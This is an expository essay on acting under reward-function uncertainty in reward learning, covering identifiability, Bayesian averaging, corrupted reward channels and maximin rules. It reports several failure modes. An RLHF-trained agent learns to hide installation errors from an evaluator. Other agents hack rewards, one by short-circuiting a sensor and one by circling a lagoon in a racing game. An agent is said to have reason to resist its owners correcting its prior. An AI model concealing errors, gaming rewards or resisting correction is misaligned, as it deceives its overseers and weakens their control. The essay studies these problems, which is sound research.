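# How to act when no feedback can tell the candidate reward functions apart

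## Reward hypotheses that no feedback can separate

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what goal an artificial agent should have from people's behaviour and judgements. Engineers use it when nobody has managed to write the goal down. An algorithm looks for a goal that fits the feedback people give, and usually more than one does. Many of the differences between these goals are trivial, and asking another question would resolve many others. In some cases, though, two candidate goals fit every answer that people could ever give but call for different actions. More evidence cannot help the agent choose between them, so it needs some other rule. The main proposals range from averaging over the candidate goals to handing the decision to a person.

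### Decisions, rewards and feedback

Most work on this problem uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. For a robot in a maze, the state is the robot's position, the actions are steps in each direction, and the transition probabilities cover the chance that a wheel slips and the robot ends up somewhere else. The reward function attaches a number to each state, or to each action in each state. A policy is a rule, possibly a randomized one, for which action to take in each situation. Following a policy produces a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that run is

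G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function R. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from a record of an expert's behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that such a record contains states, actions and next states but never the rewards, whether the experts are physicians choosing treatments or pilots flying helicopters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, people compare two runs and choose the better one. Researchers usually assume that the probability of choosing the run with the higher return approaches 1 as the gap in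 return grows. An algorithm then fits a reward function that predicts people's choices.

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the feedback, whatever form the feedback takes. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much lower its expected return is than the best policy's. If the best route through the maze earns 10 and the robot's route earns 7, the regret is 3. The difficulty is that a policy can have no regret under one reward function in the feasible set and a great deal under another.

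### Ambiguity that does no harm

A feasible set with infinitely many reward functions is harmless if they all rank policies the same way. Adding 5 to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, provided all runs last equally long. Multiplying every reward by 3 also preserves the ranking. Potential shaping does too, though less obviously. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an endless run with γ below 1, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

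Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that only one more operation belongs on this list: moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing what the action pays on average. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and this redistribution turns one into the other. (Adding a constant is a special case of shaping when γ is below 1.)

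They also worked out what stays unknown after unlimited observation of a person. If the person is noisily rational, taking every action sometimes and better actions more often, the only remaining ambiguity is shaping and redistribution, so the observer learns how all policies rank. If the person always acts optimally, the observer learns which actions are best but little about how the others compare. Noise carries information because a person who rarely makes a particular mistake presumably has a lot to lose by it.

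This holds only while the environment stays fixed. Suppose a button dispenses a red or a blue token with equal chance. One reward function gives 10 for red and nothing for blue, and another gives nothing for red and 10 for blue. Pressing is worth 5 under both, so if the alternative is a sure 4, the agent should press. If the machine starts dispensing red nine times in ten, pressing is worth 9 under one function and 1 under the other, and the agent has no way of knowing which function is correct. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that after any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, the standard models of behaviour leave reward functions in the feasible set that are as far apart as their distance measure permits. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

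Rescaling a reward function is harmless while the agent considers one function at a time, but a rule that weighs several against each other depends on the units of each.

### Ambiguity that another question would settle

Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, describes an agent that has learned to go through a maze to a red door. During training, the door was the only red object, and the episode ended when the agent reached it. The agent is now in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window.

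The agent's training fits at least three reward functions, which reward reaching a red door, any door, or any red object. Because the episode always ended when the agent arrived, the training also fits three others, less likely in Armstrong's view, that reward each turn spent beside those things. The new maze has no red door, so the two red-door rewards cannot apply there. Armstrong would have the agent visit both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on how probable each reward is. If the episode then continues, only the per-turn rewards still matter, and the agent should stay beside whichever object is more likely to be the rewarded one.

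That plan is sensible for an agent that cannot ask, but this agent may well be able to, and Armstrong would have it give something up for the chance. One more training example, with a blue door in one corner and a red window in another, would distinguish "door" from "red object". The hypotheses just haven't been distinguished yet, since people could give feedback that would differ depending on which one is true.

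Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a precise version of the same remedy for a noisily rational person. With n states and k actions, a reward function is a table of n × k numbers. The person's action frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving one number per state undetermined. That number is the value the person puts on being in the state, including future prospects. Behaviour reflects the sum of immediate reward and future prospects, so an observer can raise one and lower the other without contradicting anything the person did. An observer who also sees someone with the same reward function act under a different discount factor, or with sufficiently different transition probabilities, can separate the two and determine the reward function up to an added constant.

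Their proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, extra environments can fail to help at all.

### A person of unknown rationality

People make mistakes, many of them systematic, so an observer must infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent how well the person pursues it by a planner, a function p that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and foolishness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the favorable assumption that the observer knows π perfectly and can already predict everything the person will do.

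Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

They go on to build three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, out of nothing but π:

- The planner that always puts out π, together with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and acts from habit.
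- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The person is flawlessly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that same reward function. The person does the worst available thing at every step.

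Negating both parts of the correct pair gives a more troubling one. Suppose (p, R) correctly describes a person, including their biases. Define a new planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) also predicts everything the person does. But it describes them as wanting the opposite of what they really want and consistently failing to get it. An agent that adopted this pair would try to make things as bad for the person as it could.

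Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from the milder ambiguities of shifting and rescaling rewards, and from ambiguities that a richer set of environments would resolve. A planner can account for whatever the person does in any environment. Asking the person questions doesn't solve the problem in principle, because answering is also behavior that a planner can account for. They argue that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't solve it either.

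Armstrong and Mindermann call the theorem's proof trivial. They argue that people reject degenerate accounts of their neighbours by relying on shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation cannot supply them. That seems right, and it makes the result narrower than it first appears. An agent can learn what people want if somebody builds in enough of these assumptions beforehand, but no amount of later observation will make up for assumptions that are too weak.

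### An evaluator who sees only part of what happens

An evaluator may be entirely reasonable and still leave the question open, simply by not seeing enough. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF in which the agent has access to the full state while the evaluator gets only observations, such as a log file. Having seen observations o, the evaluator forms a belief about which run of states lies behind them, and values what they saw at the expected return under that belief. Write B for the table of beliefs and G for the list of returns, and this expected return is (B·G)(o). The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability

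σ( β [ (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) ] )

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the evaluator responds to a difference. Real evaluators are less orderly than this. Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic and expect practical troubles to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

The true returns enter that formula only through B·G, so any change to G that the evaluator's beliefs average away leaves every choice probability where it was. Lang and colleagues turn this into an exact description. A rival return function G̃ produces the same feedback as G in all possible comparisons exactly when

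G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions: its expected value under the evaluator's belief is zero for every possible observation, and it is the return of some reward function on states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity, in symbols ker B ∩ im Γ. Potential shaping, under the usual technical assumptions, changes all returns by the same constant and so never moves the best policy. A G′ other than zero changes the returns of different runs by different amounts, and can move it a long way.

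In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. The reward is 1 for working drivers and 10 for a working CUDA installation. It is −5 for a failed CUDA installation and −(5 + r) if the agent hides the error message, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it and discard any error output. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. An evaluator who sees that log assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the agent having stopped.

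With settings from their experiments (an even chance that the installation works, r = 1, and a suspicion of 50%), normal logging has a true expected return of 3.5 and hiding errors has 3, because concealment only adds a penalty. But the evaluator rates hiding higher, at 4.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for normal logging. An open failure scores −4 in total, while the log of a hidden failure scores −2, halfway between the 1 for stopping and the −5 for a failure with concealment. An algorithm that treats the ratings as true returns therefore learns to hide errors. At this probability of success, it does so whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), here about 83%.

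The natural repair is to give the algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. This fails in the example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error output, so feedback can determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator sees a success and thinks both kinds are equally likely. The true reward function assigns 10 to each. Another function, which assigns 20 to success with errors switched off and 0 to success with normal logging, predicts the same choices in every comparison. Under that function, hiding errors is worth 8 and normal logging is worth −1.5.

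Lang and colleagues trained on a simulated evaluator with the correct model built in, but at the settings above the learned policy still hid errors. In three other test cases, the correct model led to the best policy and face-value learning did not. Some ambiguity remained in one of the three, and they attributed the good result there to luck.

An evaluator's partial view does not always create this ambiguity. In a companion example, the evaluator cannot distinguish a silent, successful installation of another package from no attempt to install it. Comparisons among the other logs determine enough of the state rewards to work out the missing one, so no ambiguity remains.

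Whether two reward hypotheses can be distinguished therefore depends on the channel of feedback. They are indistinguishable when they predict the same feedback whatever the agent does. Each hypothesis includes an account of how the feedback arises, which is a planner for Armstrong and Mindermann and a belief for Lang and colleagues. An evaluator who could read the agent's commands as well as the log would soon tell the two CUDA reward functions apart. Lang and colleagues expect evaluators to have such access less and less as tasks grow more complex.

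### Four options and two hypotheses

In an invented example for comparing the rules for acting, an agent looks after a company's computers overnight and can do the job in four ways, A to D. All four produce the same morning report, and evaluators can give feedback only by comparing reports. There are only two hypotheses about the true reward, H1 and H2, and they differ only in the reward they assign to overnight events that the report omits.

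| Option | Reward under H1 | Reward under H2 | How often a trusted person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| B | 0 | 60 | 9% |
| C | 60 | 35 | 20% |
| D | 45 | 45 | 70% |

Because the reports are identical whichever option the agent took, the evaluator's belief about what produced them is the same, and so is the expected return. In Lang and colleagues' model, every comparison then has a 50% chance of going either way under both H1 and H2. Watching people do the job doesn't help separate the hypotheses either, because the trusted person in the last column, whose way of working everyone accepts, chooses by custom, with the same frequencies under both hypotheses.

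The difference matters all the same. A is the best option under H1 and has a regret of 60 under H2; B is the best under H2 and has a regret of 100 under H1. (The table takes it for granted that a point under H1 is worth a point under H2.) The six rules give the agent these instructions:

- Average over the hypotheses: weight each by its probability and take the highest expected reward, which at even odds means A, with 50 against 47.5 for C.
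- Secure the best worst case, or maximin: take the option whose lowest reward is highest, which is D.
- Minimize the largest regret, or minimax regret: take C, if the agent must settle on a single option, since its regret never exceeds 40.
- Stay close to trusted behaviour: depart from the person's frequencies only as far as the expected gain warrants, so that D remains the usual choice unless the pull towards the person is weak.
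- Optimize mildly: sample from the better-scoring part of what the person might do, which for the best tenth, scored by the even-odds average, means C nine times in ten and A otherwise.
- Defer to people: leave the choice, or the power to stop the agent, to the trusted person, who would most often take D.

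## Maximizing expected reward under a prior, and a limit on every rule

Averaging over the hypotheses, the most familiar of the six rules, requires a probability for each. The probabilities an agent starts with, before any feedback, are its prior. In the overnight example, let p be the prior probability of H1. The options are then worth:

- A: 100p
- B: 60(1 − p)
- C: 60p + 35(1 − p), which is 35 + 25p
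- D: 45, whatever p is

The agent picks B when p is below 0.25, D from 0.25 to 0.4, C from 0.4 to about 0.467, and A above that. Two designers who put H1 at 46% and 47% hardly disagree, yet the first designer's agent takes C and the second's takes A. If H2 is true, C earns a reward of 35 and A earns 0.

### The case for averaging

Philosophers and economists call this rule expected utility maximization, with utility in place of reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to pursue given ends, but one with serious challengers. Some of them doubt that a rational agent always has precise probabilities.

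The best-known defence is that agents who choose in any other way waste reward. Suppose the overnight agent had a fifth option that gave 75 under H1 and 15 under H2. None of the original four beats it under both hypotheses, but tossing a coin between A and C does, with average rewards of 80 and 17.5. The fifth option is therefore dominated, and it doesn't maximize expected reward for any value of p. The complete class theorem generalizes this connection by showing that every undominated policy maximizes expected reward under some prior. Conversely, a policy that maximizes expected reward is undominated if the prior gives every hypothesis some weight. *Complete Class*, an essay by Abram Demski, proves the theorem for finitely many hypotheses and actions.

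In the proof, each policy is a point on a graph, with its reward under H1 on the horizontal axis and its reward under H2 on the vertical axis. Randomizing between two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the available policies fill a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives weights for the two hypotheses, which form a prior once scaled to add up to 1. C is a corner of the shape, and the lines that touch the shape at C correspond to values of p from 0.4 to about 0.467.

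The theorem doesn't determine the prior, though, and A, B, C and D all meet its condition. An agent that chooses D out of caution, without considering probabilities, acts the same as one that assigns H1 a probability of 30%. So the theorem gives no reason to reject a cautious rule whose choices are undominated.

Some writers think even this much is overstated. People in AI safety often cite coherence theorems to show that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows this. The complete class theorem assumes that each hypothesis attaches a number to each outcome, which is a lot to assume about agents in general, but here the reward functions supply the numbers. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, from April 2026, doesn't need that assumption. It considers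 agents whose choices depend only on the probabilities of outcomes under each option. If such an agent, when picking a successor, always prefers one that would bring about the same outcomes as itself, it must be an expected utility maximizer. The proof takes the probabilities of outcomes as given, so it doesn't help with p either.

Averaging also has practical advantages. It uses all the agent's information, whereas a rule based only on the feasible set treats a near-certain reward function the same as a one-in-a-million one. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a Bayesian method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once. Each kind contributes through its likelihood, the probability of that feedback under each reward function, so nobody has to decide by hand how much a demonstration should count relative to a comparison.

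Far-fetched hypotheses also get no more weight than their probability warrants. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, with probability one in a thousand, under which D yields 0 and the other options yield 45. If H1 and H2 split the remaining probability three to seven, the expected reward of D falls from 45 to 44.955, and the agent still chooses D. An agent that considered only worst cases would switch from D to C.

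This protection fails when an unlikely hypothesis assigns a large enough reward. If C gave a reward of 10,000 under the third hypothesis, that one chance in a thousand would add 10 to C's expected reward, and the agent would choose C. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse case, in which an agent can manipulate a person into pursuing some easily satisfied goal. The agent thinks it very unlikely that the person really wanted this goal. If satisfying it would give enough reward, the agent still maximizes expected reward by manipulating the person. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

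### Odds that never move

Feedback changes probabilities through Bayes' rule. For any record of feedback F,

P(H1 | F) / P(H2 | F) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(F | H1) / P(F | H2)]

The last ratio measures how much better H1 predicted the feedback than H2 did. Indistinguishable hypotheses predict the same feedback whatever the agent does, so this ratio is 1 for every possible F, and the agent's odds stay the same even after a million morning reports.

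Econometricians face the same difficulty in models where data can only narrow the parameters down to a set. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) split the prior for such a model into a part that data can revise and a part that data cannot, which is how probability is divided among parameter values that predict the same data. In most statistical problems, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and people who started with different priors end up in rough agreement, but here they continue to disagree about the unrevisable part however much data they collect.

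The arithmetic does not show this. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote the econometrician Dale Poirier's remark that a Bayesian analysis of such a model is always possible, given a proper prior on all the parameters. The algorithm will return a probability for H1 and an expected reward for every option, and this output will look just as it would if the data had been informative.

Feedback can shift the odds between two broad families of hypotheses even when every hypothesis in one family has a counterpart in the other that feedback cannot distinguish from it. Suppose H1 and H2 each come in a version with strict evaluators and a version with lenient ones, and the designer thinks strict evaluators have an 80% chance under H1 and a 20% chance under H2. If the odds start even, strict feedback moves them to four to one in favour of H1. But the whole shift comes from the assumed link between strictness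 and the true reward, which no feedback can check. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, prove more generally that data update the probabilities of rival models if the models are distinguishable or if they come with different priors about the observable part.

Even odds aren't neutral, because they depend on how the hypotheses are divided. Suppose H2 comes in two versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the four options. Equal weights on the three hypotheses put H1 at one third instead of one half, and the agent takes D instead of A. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the related point that a learner giving equal weight to every possible function learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen, because among the functions that fit its data, every answer to a new case is equally common. Useful learning needs an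 uneven prior, and the theory doesn't specify which one.

A designer can at least be open about how much depends on the choice. Giacomini and colleagues suggest calculating how much prior probability an assumption would need to support a given conclusion. They found that, in a standard monetary model, the conclusion that output falls after policy tightens requires a probability above 0.05 that prices don't react immediately. In the overnight example, the corresponding thresholds are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.467. People who can't agree on p may still agree that it is between 0.25 and 0.4, which is enough to settle on D.

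### A limit on every rule

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on what any rule that does without a prior can achieve. They add a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. If the true reward in state s is R(s), a number from 0 to 1, the agent observes C_s(R(s)). In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so in that state C_s turns every reward into 1.

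The agent doesn't know R or C. Suppose that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

1. Take any world, with true reward R and corruption C. Its mirror image has true reward R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and corruption C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Since every function is possible, the mirror image is possible too.
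2. In the mirror world the agent observes C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), which is exactly what it observes in the original. A policy chooses actions from what the agent has observed, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds.
3. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M be the most, and m the least, that any policy can earn in the original. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror is then t − m.
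5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. The two add up to M − m, whatever the policy.
6. So in one of the two worlds the regret is at least (M − m)/2. Choose the original world to be the one where M − m is largest. That M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in any world, which completes the proof.

For the robot, standing in the shower is a disaster if the shower reading is corrupt, and baking cakes is just as bad if the shower reading is right and the cake reading is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes all connection between observed and true reward. An agent that then maximizes observed reward resembles one trained on a randomly initialized reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the latter agent as optimizing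 hard towards an essentially arbitrary objective.

The proof holds for any policy, so the two regrets add up to the same total whether the agent averages, prepares for the worst, randomizes or imitates. Everitt and colleagues note that a version of the theorem also covers agents that learn from people's actions, from stories or from careful evaluations, if the corruption in those sources can take any form. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a person of unknown rationality, whose behaviour they treat as a corrupted version of the best behaviour for that person's reward function.

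Any rule with a better guarantee must therefore rely on an assumption that excludes some of the mirror images. The overnight example assumes that there are only two hypotheses, and neither is the other's mirror image. This is why C's largest regret there is only 40, less than half the 100 that the worst option, B, can incur. If we add the mirror image of H1, each option's reward under this third hypothesis is 100 minus its reward under H1. B's reward is then 100 and C's is 40, so C's regret is 60. With all three hypotheses, no option or mixture of options can keep its largest regret below 50.

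### High regret in an easy world

Everitt and colleagues examined whether a Bayesian agent does well when corruption is rare, if it maximizes expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. They made its task easy. Some states are known to be safe, meaning free of corruption, and at most q of the remaining n "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and there are no traps. Good states are also plentiful, with at least half the risky states having a true reward of one half or more, at least nine tenths having a true reward of one tenth or more, and so on.

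Even so, for any q ≥ 2 and n ≥ q, they found a class of worlds that meets all these conditions and in which the agent's worst-case regret, averaged over time, is 1 − 1/n. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that simply maximizes observed reward does equally badly.

In this construction, true rewards in the risky states range from 1/n to 1, and at most two states are corrupt. The agent explores, records the reward it observes in every state, and settles in the state s* with the highest expected reward given its prior and those observations. Unless s* shows the lowest observed reward, the same observations also fit a world where s* has a true reward of 1/n, the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1, and no other state is corrupt. If s* does show the lowest observed reward, a world where that observation is correct is enough for the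 argument. The agent acts the same way in all worlds that produce the same observations, so in such a world it stays in s* forever and receives 1/n per step when it could have received 1. The argument requires a prior under which one state has a strictly higher expected reward than the others after exploration. Nearly all priors meet this condition, though some very even ones may not.

A committed Bayesian can accept all of this, because the bad world has a low prior probability and no other policy has lower expected regret under that prior. But it is hard to judge how low that probability should be. Everitt and colleagues point out that in real failures the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, whereas if errors fell on states at random, the agent's favourite state would seldom be one of the few corrupt ones. For instance, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got high scores by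 circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Optimization leads the agent to states with high observed rewards, including states whose observed rewards are high by mistake, and a prior that ignores this will make the agent too confident in its favourite state. Everitt and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a form of mild optimization in which the agent chooses at random among many high-reward states.

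### Why simplicity does not choose the right hypothesis

Occam's razor is an obvious candidate for a principled prior. Its most general form measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit of length halves the hypothesis's prior weight.

Scientists can rely on simplicity without worrying much about theories that no observation can tell apart, but such ties are not harmless when the theories describe what a person wants. Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever change the odds between the angels and relativity, but the choice makes no practical difference because both theories make the same predictions.

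Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple accounts does not identify the right one. Any planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour, and a little extra code turns the behaviour into a degenerate pair, such as the habit account, in which the person wants nothing. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. The pair that reverses the person's wants needs only two more minus signs than the correct pair, so the two get comparable weight.

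They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the minimum, because it has to record how biased the person is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable account must specify the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The habit account omits this information because it doesn't separate biases from wants. If the reasonable pair is 20 bits longer, its prior weight is about a million times smaller, and no later observation will offset this.

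The conjecture is weaker than the rest of the argument, and most of the support for it is qualitative. Even a very long account of a person's wants and biases could be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics could be the shortest summary of events. In that case the reasonable pair would also be among the simplest. The result about opposites holds either way, though it assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character long, but they would already have to know the correct pair.

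Practical learning systems use cruder preferences for simplicity, such as penalties on large parameters. In an introduction to Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to all of these preferences, but finds it suggestive.

### Building assumptions into the prior

A Bayesian can reasonably reply that nobody has to use a prior of pure simplicity. A designer can give very low weight to the hypotheses that people want nothing or consistently defeat their own aims. These are normative assumptions, and a prior is a natural place for them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few such assumptions, the rest can be learned from data. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because it ignores systematic bias, and simplicity too weak.

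Engineers already work this way on narrower problems. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study reward functions that change over time, which behaviour alone leaves badly underdetermined. They assume either that the reward seldom changes or that it combines only a few features. Each assumption leads to an efficient method for recovering the reward, but the method can recover the wrong one if the assumption is false.

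A normative assumption can also turn new kinds of facts into evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. The call fits both accounts, although their reward functions are exact opposites. Somebody who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But interpreting the procedure this way requires assumptions about what its parts mean.

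So the prior can include the assumptions the agent needs, and maximizing expected reward is then a sensible way to act on them. But people have to get the prior right early. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that an agent would give up some reward to stop anyone from changing its prior, even where the change affects none of its predictions. At even odds, the overnight agent values A at 50. If its owners reset p to 0.2, it would take B, which it currently values at 30. By its present estimate, the correction would lower its reward by 20, so it has a reason to resist.

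### Feedback from another vantage point

Better feedback can distinguish the candidate reward functions without help from the prior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so the only evidence about a state with an inflated reading comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues studied decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. The shower robot could go to the kitchen and ask somebody there whether it should stand in the shower.

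Their main assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the information, and that at most q states corrupt what the agent learns there. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. It can then learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that each state meets one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from at least one state that is known to be safe.
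- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

Under the second condition, a majority vote identifies the true reward, because at most q of 2q + 1 reports are wrong and the q + 1 or more correct ones all agree. An agent that maximizes expected true reward then avoids the earlier difficulty, and its average regret falls to zero over time.

They illustrate this with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Suppose the decoupled agent receives the same report from both states: the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. The report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent knows it is correct. An ordinary reinforcement learner would observe only the current state's reward, 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the learner could exclude only (1, 0),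 which would require two corrupt states. Even the decoupled agent would need reports from three states to guarantee an answer, because if two reports conflicted, it couldn't tell which was correct.

Watching a person doesn't always give an agent independent evidence about what the person wants. In another of their examples, an agent and a person move between two places, and the agent can learn what the person wants only in the second, where it may misperceive the person's actions. It sees the person apparently trying to stay. Either the person likes the second place, or the person is trying to leave and the agent misreads every attempt. If attempts to stay and to leave succeed with suitable probabilities, both explanations predict the same movements. An agent that considers misperception less likely keeps them both in the second place permanently, and if the person wanted to leave, the agent's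 regret is the maximum possible.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories, which an agent can hear in many places, and human evaluations made in a safe laboratory come closer to meeting the conditions. These remedies suit faulty sensors better than faulty judgement, because a broken sensor in the shower doesn't affect a conversation in the kitchen, while a person's bias may affect every evaluation they give, wherever the agent hears it. If all the observers share the same mistake, a majority vote will confirm it. The overnight evaluators have the same problem, since they all read the same report.

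## Maximizing the worst-case reward

An agent that can't get better feedback and has no reliable probabilities can still compare the lowest reward each option might bring. In the overnight example, the lowest rewards are 0 for A, 0 for B, 35 for C and 45 for D, so the maximin choice is D. Randomizing doesn't help, because any mixture that includes another option averages less than 45 under at least one of H1 and H2.

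The best argument for the rule is that the reward it guarantees doesn't depend on p. D yields 45 whichever hypothesis is true, and no other policy guarantees as much. An agent that averages at even odds values A at 50, but A actually yields either 100 or 0. The company's owners can rely on the 45 without accepting anybody's probabilities, as long as they accept that the true reward function is on the list.

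### From Wald to sets of priors

In statistics the rule goes back to Abraham Wald. In *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), he studied ways of drawing conclusions from data that minimize the largest expected loss. A loss is a negative reward, so this is the same rule as maximin. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Minimax statistical procedure* describes such procedures as useful when a statistician has no prior information about the unknown quantity.

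The designer often knows something about p, but not its exact value. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replace the single prior with a set of priors and value each option at the lowest expected reward that any prior in the set gives it. If the set contains every p from 0 to 1, this rule is ordinary maximin. If the designer is sure only that p lies between 0.42 and 0.6, then A is worth 42, B 24, C 45.5 and D 45, so the agent takes C.

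Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms about preferences. Most of the axioms are the usual ones, such as transitivity, and two do the special work:

- *Uncertainty aversion.* Somebody who is indifferent between two options likes a coin toss between them at least as much. A and B each have a low of 0, but a coin toss between them averages 50 under H1 and 30 under H2, so its low is 30.
- *Certainty-independence.* Mixing two options with a third that pays the same in every case doesn't change which of the two is better.

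A maximin agent violates the stronger independence axiom of expected utility theory, in which the third option can be anything. The agent is indifferent between A and a sure 0, since both have a worst-case reward of 0. Because B pays off exactly where A fails, mixing A half and half with B raises the worst case to 30, while mixing the sure 0 with B leaves it at 0. Mixing each with D instead, which pays 45 regardless, raises both worst cases to 22.5.

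Gilboa and Schmeidler show that preferences satisfying the axioms determine the set of priors uniquely, except in a degenerate case. But the set describes the person's preferences, and the axioms don't specify how wide it should be. The complete class theorem similarly leaves the choice of prior open.

### A separate adversary in every state

Most tasks take more than one decision, which makes the worst case harder to compute. A robust MDP treats the problem as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary sees it and picks the member of the uncertainty set that gives that policy the lowest return. The agent tries to pick the policy that does best against this adversary.

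The early theory concerned uncertain transition probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from limited data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, built on Gilboa and Schmeidler's work and showed when the standard method for solving MDPs carries over. That method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the task, so that the value of every later state is available when the agent compares its actions now. If the rewards are the uncertain part, the robust version is

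V(s) = max over actions a of { min over allowed rewards R of [ R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) ] }

In each state, the algorithm finds the lowest reward that any reward function in the set gives each action, adds the discounted value of what comes next, and chooses the action with the highest total.

This works only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in other states. In Iyengar's version, the adversary also chooses separately for each action, and the agent never needs to randomize. Iyengar warned that such an adversary is not always a sensible model.

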